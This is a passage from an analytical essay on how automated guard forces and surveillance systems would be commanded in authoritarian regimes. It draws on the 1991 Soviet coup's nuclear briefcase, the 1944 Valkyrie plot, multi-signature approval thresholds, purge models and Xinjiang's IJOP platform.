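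The off-duty officers knew even less, because their lodgings in a nearby town had no radio, television or telephone. Their commander, Colonel Vasil'ev, arrived the next morning for the change of shift. A border guard colonel refused to let him in, realised he had not heard the news, and gave him a transistor radio. Vasil'ev heard on it that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, although as far as he knew the president was well and due to fly home that day.

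In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division that connected the president to the nuclear forces. On the morning of 19 August, a duty officer told him that a rockslide near Foros had cut the cable. Boldyrev had already heard the radio and understood that there had been no rockslide. He tried to telephone his officers, but the government exchange in Yalta, which the KGB ran, would not connect him until one of the KGB's deputy heads gave permission. He then passed on an order to bring the officers and the terminal to Moscow. The officers left that evening in Gorbachev's plane, with a terminal that no longer worked because somebody had erased its memory.

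The watch officers were supposed to take operational orders only from the president. In practice the KGB decided who entered and left the grounds, and the General Staff told the officers where to go.

The plotters seem to have cared more about silencing Gorbachev than about his codes. In the Soviet chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), Nikolai Sokov cites Kryuchkov's later explanation that the plotters cut the lines to stop Gorbachev from calling Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, or George Bush. According to Sokov, Yazov learned only on the morning of 19 August that the briefcase was still in Crimea.

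### Could the system work without the president?

Boldyrev told the prosecutors that the whole system of control over the strategic nuclear forces stopped working if the president's terminal lost its connection to the central command post. He ran the division concerned, so his account deserves weight.

Stepankov had Boldyrev's testimony but, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, concluded that the briefcase was not essential and that the top generals of the army and the KGB had held control. Yuri Maslyukov, head of the commission that supervised the defence industry, supported him by saying that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without presidential authorization. Boldyrev's own behaviour fits Stepankov's conclusion better than his testimony does. When he heard on the evening of 18 August that contact with the president had failed, he asked someone to look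 into it and went home as usual, which he probably would not have done if he believed that his country had just lost its nuclear deterrent.

Both men may have been right about different acts. Gennady Pavlov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear systems for thirty years, told a US Senate subcommittee that September that the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff all had to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The exception, he said, was a reply to a nuclear attack, when the process would be more automatic (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup*, 1991). If so, the loss of Gorbachev's terminal would have blocked a first strike but left retaliation possible.

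In Sokov's account, by contrast, the other two terminals normally let their owners confer with the president but not order a launch. They gained that power only if the forces were already on heightened alert and the president's terminal had been out of contact for a long time. Isolating Gorbachev would then have strengthened Yazov and Moiseyev. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, also writes in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* that those two men held the power to launch for three days. He bases this on the fact that the General Staff physically held the codes.

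Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had made all three briefcases useless by changing the codes while Gorbachev was out of reach. Tsypkin cites a similar report that operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining terminals after the president's terminal vanished. Even if these reports are correct, the General Staff might still have been able to launch without a briefcase.

The witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. Moiseyev had to show that he had not helped the plotters, since early reports listed him among them. The Los Angeles Times printed this as fact in *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), then published a correction the next day saying that it was not established. Gorbachev, who wanted Western help, assured Senator Sam Nunn on 2 September that the weapons had never been at risk of leaving central control. Nunn was not reassured,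 according to the National Security Archive (2021), which published the Soviet record of their talk. Many details of the system are still secret, so the dispute over the terminals may remain unresolved. But in all of these accounts, Gorbachev could neither order nor forbid a launch after 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, although he was still the lawful president.

The power did not pass to Yanayev, the vice-president who claimed Gorbachev's office, either. Under Soviet rules, as Blair reconstructed them, the vice-president would receive a spare terminal if the president died or left office. Only the military could activate it, and there is no evidence that they did. Yanayev's hands shook at his press conference, and he drank throughout the coup. Tsypkin thinks the officers in charge were reluctant to give him the symbol of supreme power and then face revenge from Gorbachev or Yeltsin. They were judging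 which side would win, as Singh's account of coups would predict, and whether Yanayev got a working terminal depended on their judgement.

### The commanders who meant to refuse

Even a valid launch order had to pass through the men who ran the missiles, submarines and bombers. Blair told the same Senate hearing that the chiefs of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force had "decided among themselves to disobey any launch orders from the coup plotters". He found it unsettling that the main obstacle had been individual commanders' opposition. Tsypkin repeats the story, citing "well-informed sources", and adds that the three agreed to switch the strategic control system to manual.

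By September 1991 every Soviet general had reason to say that he had opposed the coup, so evidence from the coup itself is more reliable. The blog Vukutu reproduces a Chicago Tribune report of 28 August in which Blair said that US intelligence had overheard General Yuri Maksimov, the head of the rocket forces, ordering his mobile missiles back to base from the field. That order was highly unusual during a crisis and fits the story of the pact, but it doesn't show what Maksimov was thinking.

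Sokov doubts that the service chiefs were much of a barrier. On 19 August the Emergency Committee put the nuclear forces on higher alert, and he believes the order bypassed the chiefs. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the far east, told him that technicians loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft that morning, for the first time the navigator could remember. The crews received two envelopes, one with codes for arming the weapons and one with a target. After an hour the base moved to a lower alert, with the aircraft able to take off within four hours. The air force chief, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup but did not prevent the alert.

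Public testimony supports part of this account. General Konstantin Kobets, who had helped to defend Yeltsin's parliament building, led the official review of the high command's conduct. In *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996), a translated transcript of hearings held in February 1992, he says that the alert reached missile submarines in the Arctic and that crews hung the appropriate weapons on aircraft. This followed existing plans, which required commanders to open sealed packages on a given signal and follow the instructions inside. Kobets says that anyone who failed to do so should have faced a court martial.

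The alert does not disprove the pact, because the chiefs had reportedly agreed to refuse a launch, and loading a weapon falls well short of one. But it shows that an order in the proper form could be widely obeyed even when it came from a minister who had joined a coup. Shaposhnikov told the same hearing that practically everyone who received Yazov's directive had complied with it. As the new defence minister, he blamed nobody for complying, but he dismissed commanders who had gone further, for example by organising meetings in support of the Emergency Committee or punishing subordinates who opposed it. Kobets added that no law had made the president supreme commander in peacetime, which left the legal question behind the order unsettled.

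The generals were warier about using force on civilians. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) says they refused partly because the plotters would not put such orders in writing. It quotes a complaint that since 1988 orders to deploy troops against civilians had come only by telephone, and that Gorbachev then behaved as if he had known nothing. Shaposhnikov's remedy was to stop oral orders to move troops and to require two signatures, his own and that of the chief of the General Staff, so that it would be clear who was issuing the order. Automated systems that accept only signed orders would force plotters to leave this kind of evidence every time, which the 1991 plotters might have found harder to accept than losing the nuclear briefcase.

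### Orders from an army office, July 1944

The German officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 controlled an office and its message room. The Reserve Army commanded the troops inside Germany, and Hitler had approved a plan, Operation Valkyrie, for using them to put down an uprising. Stauffenberg, the Reserve Army's chief of staff, and his fellow plotters had rewritten the plan so that the same troops would take over the government.

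Only Hitler or the Reserve Army's commander, General Friedrich Fromm, had the authority to activate Valkyrie. Fromm telephoned Hitler's headquarters that afternoon, heard that Hitler was alive, and refused. The plotters locked him up and sent out the orders anyway, one of them under his name. The orders came by teleprinter from the proper office and followed a plan that the recipients already had in their safes. In Paris, the military governor arrested more than a thousand men of the SS and its security service. In Berlin, Remer's battalion sealed off the government quarter.

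The plotters could not cut off communications from Hitler's headquarters, which soon began sending denials that reached some military districts at about the same time as the plotters' own messages. Hitler also took away the plotters' office by appointing Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to command the Reserve Army in Fromm's place. Remer could trust that the voice on Goebbels's telephone was Hitler's partly because he had met Hitler, who had decorated him a few months earlier.

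Machines bound to an office would have obeyed the Valkyrie orders if the plotters had Fromm's credential, but only until somebody recorded Himmler's appointment, while machines bound to Hitler by name would have ignored the orders from the start. Because Hitler survived the bomb, neither design would have given the plotters lasting control of the machines.

### Lord Xinling's stolen tally

In ancient China, a ruler and his general each held half of a bronze tiger, and an order to move troops was valid only if the messenger's half fitted the general's. An inscription on one surviving tally, from the state of Qin, requires a match before anyone moves more than fifty soldiers. It waives the requirement if the beacon fires are burning, because an attack would leave no time to consult the king.

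Sima Qian, writing about a century and a half later, tells how Lord Xinling, a prince of the state of Wei, got round the tally system in 257 BC. Qin was besieging the capital of Zhao, a neighbouring state where Lord Xinling's sister was married to a leading nobleman. The king of Wei sent General Jin Bi with 100,000 men to help Zhao, but a threat from Qin frightened him into ordering the general to halt. The king kept his half of the tally in his bedroom. His favourite concubine, Lady Ru, stole it for Lord Xinling because he had avenged her father's murder.

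The tally fitted, but Jin Bi was suspicious because a prince had arrived in a single carriage to take over his great army on the frontier. Lord Xinling's adviser had foreseen this and sent along a butcher named Zhu Hai, who killed the general with an iron hammer hidden in his sleeve. Lord Xinling took command, sent some of the men home, and helped drive off the Qin army with the remaining 80,000. He then sent the troops back to Wei and stayed in Zhao for ten years because his brother the king was furious.

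Details such as the hammer may be partly invented. The tally proved only that its bearer had the king's half, and Jin Bi doubted the order because of everything else he could see. A drone would have obeyed once it found that the halves matched. Lord Xinling would still have needed Lady Ru to steal the king's half, but he would not have needed the butcher to kill Jin Bi.

### What the registry keeper can do

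With machines, a valid credential therefore gives its holder most of the physical ability to use them. The 1991 plotters could leave the briefcase for later because they had the minister and the chief of staff on their side. Anyone trying to take control of an automated guard would want the leader's token in the first hour. They would also want to void everybody else's credentials, which is often easier because they don't have to find the holders or take anything from them.

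Voiding a key or code requires the help of whoever keeps the registry. That official can influence the outcome in ways that hardly look like taking sides, such as saying that a document lacks a stamp or waiting for a confirmation he knows will be slow. The officers who never activated a terminal for Yanayev may have done no more than this. Their inaction had little consequence because nobody needed to use a nuclear weapon during those three days. But a guard force opens and closes gates all day, so a registry keeper who leaves the chairman's post blank in effect chooses the fallback rule and whichever contender it favours.

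If the registry keeper acts before the succession is settled, his guess about who will win may help that man win. The man he enters as chairman gets the drones, and other officials hurry to join him when they see that he has them. The vice-chairman in the compound therefore has good reason to telephone the registry keeper before calling the premier. Each contender would try to win the keeper over long beforehand, or at least to learn something that could frighten him.

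The leader can see this too, and might choose a minor official to keep the registry, have him watched and replace him often. A frightened clerk without allies poses little threat while the leader lives, but would be easy to coerce when the leader dies. Dividing the work between two officials from rival agencies would make the registry harder to capture, though either could then block a change, as with any shared key. A registry also needs regular upkeep. In December 1963, according to Tertrais, the head of the White House Military Office found that nobody had updated the authenticator codes for six months, a period in which Kennedy had been assassinated and Johnson had taken office.

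Control of the network can matter as much as control of the registry. The KGB didn't need Gorbachev's codes to take control of the nuclear weapons from him, because it ran his telephones and his bodyguard. Sokov notes that it was enough for three people to collude: the KGB chairman, the defence minister and the chief of staff. After the coup, the new rulers mostly changed the organisations. They took the leaders' bodyguards and the government's communications away from the KGB and, as far as is known, left the nuclear command system as it was. Vladimir Putin later reunited several of the KGB's successors, but he kept his bodyguards and communications in a separate service that answers to him. A ruler with an automated guard would have the same reason to keep the people who run its network apart from the people who run its registry.

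Credentials also influence people who never check them. When Yeltsin had heart surgery in 1996, his prime minister took the nuclear briefcase, and Yeltsin's staff heavily publicized his taking it back as soon as he woke from the anaesthetic. The public could see who had the briefcase, even though experts disagreed about what it could do. A contender might gain followers by appearing on television with the dead leader's token, even after the registry keeper had disabled it.

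### When software can imitate the leader

France's first nuclear commanders were supposed to recognise their leader's voice, as Remer did. Early French arrangements were rudimentary, Tertrais writes, and President Charles de Gaulle thought his voice distinctive enough for his commanders to know that an order came from him. He had some reason for confidence, because when four retired generals seized Algiers in April 1961, conscripts heard him on their transistor radios forbidding every soldier to obey the generals, and many took his side.

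Software can now copy a voice from a short recording and generate a plausible face for a video call. In March 2022 a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, and he quickly answered it with a video of his own. In early 2024 an employee of an engineering firm in Hong Kong paid about 25 million dollars after a video meeting in which the finance chief and the other colleagues were all imitations.

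Zelensky could rebut the deepfake of him because he was alive and free. A leader who has just died, or whose captors control his phone, can't. The courtiers who hid the First Emperor's death kept sending meals to his carriage and used salted fish to mask the smell. Modern courtiers could also fake the live broadcast that suspicious rivals demand. Once rivals learned this, they would accept only a meeting in person as proof.

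Doubt can also hurt a leader whose message is genuine. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in October 2018 and stayed abroad for months. He looked stiff and strange in his televised New Year message, and some opponents suspected it was fake. A week later a few soldiers seized the state radio station and said the message had deepened their doubts about his fitness to govern. The government defeated them within hours. Specialists who examined the video found no clear sign of manipulation, and Bongo later reappeared in public, visibly affected by his illness.

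A drone that checks digital signatures does not act on voice commands, so imitating the leader's voice cannot control it directly. But a fake call could still deceive the registry keeper, the duty officer or the technicians. If they stop trusting voices, they will rely more on keys, and the leader's token will become more valuable to anyone who takes it. Under such a rule, Hitler's call to Remer would have had no effect unless Hitler could also sign an order, and plotters who had his token would have been more credible than he was. As voices become easier to imitate, named-leader binding ties the force less to the leader himself and more to the device he carries.

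Colleagues who know the leader can still go and see him in person. That takes time on a night when others are acting within minutes, and it gives the decision to whoever controls access to his bedroom.

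## What happens if several members of a ruling body must approve?

Under a collective binding, a dead leader's token counts as only one approval. If the compound's machines require four approvals out of seven, a vice-chairman who has his own key and gets the leader's token from the secretary still needs two more. A faked call in the leader's voice would have to deceive two other committee members, who live a few minutes' walk from the leader and could check on him in person.

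### The case for several signatures

Machines that only check signatures cannot hesitate as human guards do, but requiring several members of a ruling body to approve an order gives those members a chance to hesitate instead. General Xu went to prison after suggesting that more bodies should consider martial law. If the machines required those bodies' approval, no officer would have to risk his career by asking for it.

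The leader's death would also disrupt the force less, because the other six of the seven approvers could still command it. The force would neither freeze nor pass overnight to an heir, and killing the leader would only open one seat. Contenders would have to bargain with colleagues for signatures, and any colleague could warn the target. If each person approached has a one-in-five chance of giving the plot away, a member who needs three others would stay undetected about half the time, and one who needs five about a third of the time.

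Davidson and colleagues propose a version of this for armies, in which a large group of autonomous weapons could act together only on orders that several people had approved. Larger changes in the group's strategic objectives could require approval from more people, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. They offer this as one possible direction, give no numbers, and say they are very unsure which rules would work best. A party-state would also lack an independent court to veto orders.

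In the compound, such a scale might let one officer change a patrol route but require four members to seal the gates and six to turn the machines against a committee member. Someone then has to decide how big a change each order makes. If an official rates the orders, a biased official can let four members do what should have taken six. If software compares each order with the previous one, a faction can change what the force does in small steps and never reach the higher threshold. Comparing each order with a fixed baseline, such as the force's normal duties, would make this harder, though the faction would then try to change the baseline.

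### Where to set the threshold

Requiring more approvals makes the force harder to misuse but easier to paralyse. If an order needs k approvals from n members, any n − k + 1 members can block it by refusing, because fewer than k remain. A threshold of half or less would be dangerous because rival factions could each issue valid orders. With a threshold of three out of seven, for example, two factions of three could do so, and the machines would have to obey both.

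Members can also fail to approve because nobody can reach them. Suppose each of the seven is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that exactly six are reachable is 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or 37.2 per cent, and the chance that all seven are is 0.9⁷, or 47.8 per cent. A threshold of six can therefore be met 85.0 per cent of the time.

| Approvals required | Blocking group | Chance that enough members are reachable |
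|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 97.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 85.0% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 47.8% |

The assumption of independence makes the two lower thresholds look more reliable than they are. Members of a ruling committee often live in the same compound, fly to the same summits and use the same telephone exchange, so one cut cable could make all of them unreachable. If the seven were always reachable or unreachable together, every threshold could be met 90 per cent of the time, which is worse than the table shows for four or five approvals and better for six or seven. The figures also cover only whether members can answer, and those who can may still refuse or wait to see what the others do.

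The leader's death removes one approver for certain. With six of the seven members left, a threshold of four still works 98.4 per cent of the time, but a threshold of six works only 53.1 per cent of the time, and a threshold of seven never works. A unanimity rule therefore has the same main weakness as binding the force to a named leader, except that the death of any of seven people, rather than one, freezes the force until someone fills the seat.

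### If a faction arrests two members

Suppose the leader is alive but too ill to stop a quarrel, and the vice-chairman has two allies on the committee. Soldiers loyal to the vice-chairman arrest two of his opponents, leaving five members free. The designer must have decided beforehand whether the number of approvals required stays fixed or the system recalculates it for the remaining members. The table shows the chance, under each rule, that enough of the five can be reached.

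| Rule for seven members | Fixed number | Recalculated for five |
|---|---|---|
| 4, a majority | 4 of 5 (91.9%) | 3 of 5 (99.1%) |
| 5, at least two thirds | 5 of 5 (59.0%) | 4 of 5 (91.9%) |
| 6, all but one | Nobody can command | 4 of 5 (91.9%) |
| 7, everyone | Nobody can command | 5 of 5 (59.0%) |

If the system recalculates the majority after the two arrests, the vice-chairman gains control of the machines, because he and his allies were three of seven members and are now three of five. A few soldiers willing to make the arrests are enough to win him the whole automated force. If the required number of approvals stays at four, his faction still has only three and must win over one of the two remaining opponents.

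If the number of approvals is fixed at six, the same two arrests stop anyone from commanding the machines, which helps a plotter who has the garrison behind him and fears the drones. If it is fixed at four, he would have to remove four members to do this, so a fixed majority is the hardest of these rules to exploit by arrest. But it fails if members disappear and nobody replaces them. China's Central Military Commission is down to two active members, so a guard that needed four of its members to approve would have accepted no orders since January 2026.

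All of this assumes that an arrested member stops approving orders. If the captors have each arrested member's token and can force him to reveal his passcode, the two arrests give the vice-chairman two more approvals, for a total of five. The threshold then gives no protection under either rule. A live face scan helps little, because the captors can put the member in front of the scanner. A designer could give each member a second passcode that appears to work but warns the system that he is under duress, as some burglar alarms do, though a member would need the courage to use it.

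### Why colleagues might purge each other

If a committee commands the machines by majority vote, the majority could use them against the other members. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models such purges. In the model, any group with more than half of a ruling body's total power can expel the rest and share the benefits of rule among fewer people. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop there, so each member considers whether he would survive the next purge before joining one. A body is stable if no group strong enough to carry out a purge would want to.

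Take the case in which members have almost equal power. Because the small differences between them rule out exact ties, one of any two people is always slightly stronger. The results follow by working upwards from the smallest body:

- One ruler is stable, because nobody is left to expel him.
- Two are unstable, because the slightly stronger one expels the other.
- Three are stable. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of those two would then be next, so he refuses.
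- Four are unstable. Three of them can expel the fourth and then be safe with each other.
- Five are unstable for the same reason, since three of five is a majority.
- Six are unstable, because the stronger half can expel the weaker half, and three are safe.
- Seven are stable. A purge needs at least four votes, and a group of four, five or six would later shrink to three. Those who expect to go in the second round refuse to join the first, and the three who would survive cannot carry a vote of seven.

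Larger stable bodies follow the same pattern. Each stable size is the smallest in which the previous one is no longer a majority, so 15 follows 7 and 31 follows 15.

In this model, a committee of seven is safe from purges only while it has all seven members. If the leader dies, six remain, and any three who are slightly stronger than the other three have reason to expel them. If two members are arrested instead, the remaining five face the same danger. Filling the vacant seats quickly would protect everyone, but the members must first agree on replacements, and each choice shifts the balance of power.

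If machines counted signatures, the result would change, because no member would be slightly stronger than another. In a committee of two, a majority would require both signatures, so neither member could expel the other. A committee of three would then be unstable, because two members could expel the third and be safe. Four is stable, but seven is not, because four of the seven can expel the rest and then be safe from one another. Requiring four signatures whatever the committee's size would also make seven unstable, since the remaining four could expel nobody without the victim's own signature. Giving the chairman a casting vote would break ties and restore the original sequence, so the rule for tied votes could determine whether a committee of seven is stable.

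The model leaves out much of what makes real purges dangerous. Its members know each other's strength and foresee every later step. Beria's colleagues, by contrast, planned his arrest in secret because they feared he would strike first. A purge in the model needs only enough power, with no guards to get past. The model also omits families, friendships, shared crimes and everyone outside the body.

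The model has a mixed record on China's Standing Committee. In June 1989 the party removed Zhao Ziyang and Hu Qili from the five-member committee, leaving three, as the model predicts. But Deng Xiaoping, who was not a member, made that decision. From 2002 to 2012 the committee had nine members, which the model treats as unstable, yet no majority purged the rest. Members expected to retire on a known date, which may have given them less reason to attack each other. The model is more useful for showing that a vacancy can change everyone's incentives at once than for deciding how many seats a committee should have.

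### Which body counts: Moscow, June 1957

If automated forces are bound to obey a group, the rules must also name the body whose members approve orders. In June 1957 Soviet leaders fought over which body's approval counted. Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, who had all been close to Stalin, tried to remove Khrushchev, by then the party's first secretary, at a Presidium meeting on 18 June. Seven of the eleven full members turned against him, and Bulganin, now premier, took over as chair.

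Khrushchev answered that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could dismiss him. The party's rules supported him, but the Committee had been approving the Presidium's decisions for decades. Zhukov, now defence minister, and Ivan Serov, head of the KGB, sided with Khrushchev. Military aircraft flew Committee members in from the provinces. About twenty members already in Moscow went to the Kremlin and demanded that the Presidium hear them.

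The Presidium majority gave way after four days. The Central Committee met from 22 to 29 June and expelled Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich from both bodies. Khrushchev sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan. In October he dismissed Zhukov, whose support had helped to save him and could have helped a future rival.

Automated guards that took orders from a majority of the Presidium would have obeyed Khrushchev's opponents, who could have used them to shut the Kremlin gates on the twenty visitors and close the airfields. The Central Committee might never have met. If the rule had required eight of the eleven votes, Khrushchev and the three members who stood by him could have blocked any order. Neither side could then have used the machines, and Zhukov's aircraft would have mattered as much as they actually did.

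A guard that took orders only from the Central Committee would have needed more than sixty signatures from people spread across the Soviet Union. With digital keys, they could have signed from home without flying to Moscow. Khrushchev's opponents would then have tried to cut the provinces off from the network, and Serov's KGB would have been well placed to stop them.

When Brezhnev and his allies moved against Khrushchev in 1964, they sounded out Central Committee members before calling him back to Moscow, then took the decision to both the Presidium and the Central Committee. Guards bound to either body would have accepted the result. If a system required approval from both, plotters would have to prepare just as thoroughly, which would give the leader more chances to hear of the plot.

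### Who approves nuclear use in China

China's nuclear weapons may be the closest existing example of weapons bound to a collective body in a party-state. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, writes that the top military leaders on the Central Military Commission and the top political leaders on the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise both alerting and using the weapons. She found no evidence that they had delegated this authority in advance in case an attack killed them.

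Her statement about authorisation rests on one Chinese source, a 2015 book on the party's military reforms from the army's Academy of Military Science. Elsewhere in the study she says the CMC and the Politburo order a higher alert, without specifying the Politburo's Standing Committee. This may be loose wording, but it matters because the Politburo has about two dozen members and the Standing Committee has seven. She also notes that the legal framework is not public, so outsiders don't know whether the members vote, whether they must be unanimous, or what happens if one body agrees and the other does not.

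Logan (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, also treats nuclear launch as a decision for members of both bodies. He cites Cunningham on Chinese nuclear command, so this is weak confirmation.

The Standing Committee and the CMC are less independent than they sound. The party's general secretary chairs the CMC, and no general has sat on the Standing Committee since 1997, according to the Asia Society. Xi is now the only member of both, so he could tell each what the other's members think, and few of them could check. Under the CMC chairman responsibility system, he also has the final say within the commission, whose only other active member is Zhang Shengmin. The public evidence therefore fits either a real requirement for joint approval or a decision that Xi makes alone after informing his colleagues. If he died, the first arrangement would leave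 six members on the Standing Committee and one on the CMC, while the second would leave nobody with clear authority.

One episode suggests that one man can take control of forces that written rules place under a body. Regulations of 1967 put the missile force under the direct control of the CMC. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, Marshal Lin Biao, who was running the army's affairs, put the force on alert with an order known as his "No. 1 Order". Cunningham calls this the only known alert of China's nuclear force, and cites the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai, who say the order explicitly covered the missile units. Wu Riqiang points out that the missiles of the time could not reach a Soviet city. Reliable evidence about the episode is scarce, and political upheaval had badly weakened the party's institutions by then.

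Below the top leadership, China has also made nuclear launches depend on cooperation by keeping warheads and missiles apart. In peacetime it stored most warheads in a central depot in the mountains of Shaanxi province, so a missile unit acting alone had none to fire. Cunningham thinks China probably has technical locks as well, which would make the separation redundant, and infers from its continued use that the leaders value control highly. The automated command network also lets headquarters skip levels and send orders straight to a launch company, so fewer people are involved in carrying out an order even though approval at the top can remain collective.

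### How long the fourth signature takes

Waiting for colleagues to approve takes time, and a country that wants to launch its missiles before incoming ones land has only minutes to decide. Logan, crediting the point to the analyst Phillip Saunders, told the commission that such a posture would force China either to delegate launch authority in advance or to leave some members of the CMC or the Standing Committee out of the decision. China could also try to help members understand the warning faster. A 2025 Jamestown Foundation article reports that the move towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process the data. But if all seven members rely on the same computer's assessment, their approvals provide only one independent check on whether an attack is under way.

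A guard force's delay depends strongly on how many members must approve. Suppose members take ten minutes on average to answer a request, with a few taking much longer, and their waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the standard model for such waits. The fourth of seven signatures then arrives after 10 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4) minutes on average, or just under eight minutes. The seventh takes nearly 26 minutes, because the force must wait for the slowest member. A majority rule is therefore fast enough to seal a compound while a mob is still gathering, but too slow to stop intruders already at the gate.

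Designers usually let one officer act immediately in an emergency, with the order lapsing unless four members confirm it within, say, half an hour. This works well in a fire. On the night the leader dies, however, the vice-chairman could use the power to seal the gates. Half an hour may be all he needs to keep his colleagues apart, and during that time he can prevent them from confirming or cancelling any order. Limiting the power to one gate at a time, and forbidding a second use without approval, would make it harder to abuse.

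### When neither side has enough votes

An evenly split committee cannot command its machines if orders need a majority. After Mao's death, the Standing Committee's four remaining members were divided equally between Hua Guofeng's side and the Gang of Four. A guard that needed approval from three of them would have obeyed neither side. A guard bound to the full Politburo might have obeyed Hua, but he would have had to ask for the votes openly, which would have warned the Gang.

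Deadlock favours whoever is content with the status quo and whoever has human troops. Hua had the central guard unit, so he would not have needed the machines. A designer who fears deadlock can make the threshold fall after a delay, for example from five approvals to four after 24 hours, but a faction of four would then have a strong reason to refuse compromise until the next day. A casting vote for the chairman also ends deadlock, but the chairman may have just died, in which case the two sides will fight over who is acting chairman.

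Requiring several members' approval does less harm if stopping the machines takes fewer people than starting them. Davidson and colleagues recommend a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that humans control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. If any two members of seven could use it, a small minority could halt a purge. But a plotter with tanks could capture two members and use the switch to turn off the ruling body's defences. It might be safer to let two members stop an attack or an arrest but not the ordinary protection of the compound, if the system can distinguish between them.

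### Seven loyalists

The hardest objection to answer is that, while the leader lives, he chooses his colleagues. If he can appoint and remove all seven members, he can get the four required signatures by asking for them. Calculations of how many members can block an order assume that members decide for themselves, but if they always follow the leader, he effectively decides alone.

Rulers have good reason to fill such committees with loyalists. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research that explains why dictators give loyalists jobs that require competence, and treats these appointments as a way to survive threats such as palace coups. The same economists' earlier paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), argued that a competent minister is more dangerous to employ because he is better at judging which plots will succeed. Requiring a committee's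 approval to command the guard would strengthen the motive to appoint loyalists, because each seat would carry a share of control. A council that a ruler accepted as a concession could soon be full of loyalists.

Members who disagree may sign anyway. In May 1989, by most accounts, only two of the Standing Committee's five members backed martial law, two opposed it and one took neither side. The order went ahead because Deng wanted it, though he had no seat on the committee. Signatures that identify the signer make dissent riskier, because the leader can see who held back. A joint signature that hides the signers gives dissenters some protection. If four approvals never arrive, the leader knows that at least four members withheld theirs, but not which ones. The same secrecy would protect members who approved a massacre, so a designer has to choose between protecting those who refuse and holding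 those who agree to account.

The objection that a packed committee behaves like a single vote is much weaker once the leader dies. Its members no longer have a common leader, and they may quickly split into factions behind different heirs. The men in Stalin's Presidium had owed him their careers and feared for their lives under him, yet within four months of his death they had arrested Beria, a fellow member. Even a packed committee could therefore become a real check after the ruler's death. It would do little to restrain the ruler himself, however, and its members would be using their power to refuse for the first time, in a crisis.

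## Who may point the surveillance system at whom?

A committee member can help to stop a colleague's arrest by withholding his signature, but he can't stop the others from watching that colleague, because the approval rules described so far cover only machines that act. The compound's cameras also record who visited whom, and an operator can read that record with an ordinary login. At 2:50 a.m., ten minutes after the machines reject the order to seal the gates, the vice-chairman could ask the control room where the other committee members are. Knowing this might help him more than sealing the gates would, and nobody outside the room would know he had asked.

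Reading someone's file is harder to detect and undo than sealing a compound, which the people inside soon notice and the next chairman can reverse. The file's subject sees no change, and revoking the reader's credential prevents further searches but doesn't erase what he has already learned or copied. He may use it years later, when he needs a vote. The records also cover the people who will choose the next leader, so a man who can read their files can put pressure on them before they vote. Beria's colleagues feared this in 1953.

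### Access rights on a real platform

The best-documented platform of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in Xinjiang, in western China, use to monitor the population, above all Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones, and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined a November 2017 version of the phone app officials use to access it, and the security firm Cure53 reverse-engineered the app's code. The findings, published in 2019, show who can do what on the platform.

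| User | What the app allows | Check on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Official or police officer | Search by name, identity number, household utility number or building address | His location and identifying details go with each report he submits |
| The same official, seeking a "full profile" | Open everything held on one person | A superior must approve |
| Holder of administrative rights | Record foreigners entering Xinjiang, and assign some flagged people to colleagues | None described |
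| Supervisor | Give subordinates tasks and follow their scores | None described |
| Staff of the central system | Unknown | Unknown |

The known checks all let a superior control a subordinate. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) found that when an officer files a report on someone who has stayed abroad too long, the record includes the officer's identity, organisation and location. A police chief can therefore reconstruct what his officers did all day, but nothing in the app shows who could do the same to him.

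A senior official may not need a login to search the system. Human Rights Watch quotes a work team's account, from February 2018, of a village party secretary in Tekes County showing the system to his superior. The secretary picked a household at random, and a technician immediately brought up its coordinates and information about the family. He then picked a vehicle and asked for its location. If the platform logs searches by account, it probably recorded these only under the technician's.

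Chinese law is not much of an obstacle to surveillance either. Human Rights Watch notes that in serious criminal cases, investigators can tap the phones of suspects and people connected to them with their own supervisors' approval and no court warrant.

Human Rights Watch never logged in to the platform and describes the central system as largely a black box. It found very little information about who can receive the data and could not establish whether the platform exchanges data with systems elsewhere in China. The app let officials record that a missing person had left Xinjiang, information that a connected system would presumably already have had.

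Later discoveries have added more about how officials use the platform than about who can see into it. In 2019 ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published four leaked secret bulletins that guided the platform's daily use. The Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Translation of Integrated Operating Platform Work Instructions* gives an English version of instructions for the platform's workers, which cover how information moves between administrative units. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026) still names the IJOP among the platforms that centralise the region's data. Her study of government records also points to the staff of the data centres, whom an app would not reveal. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Telecom runs at least four of these centres in the region. Whoever maintains the servers may be able to copy a file without making a search, though encryption could prevent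 this.

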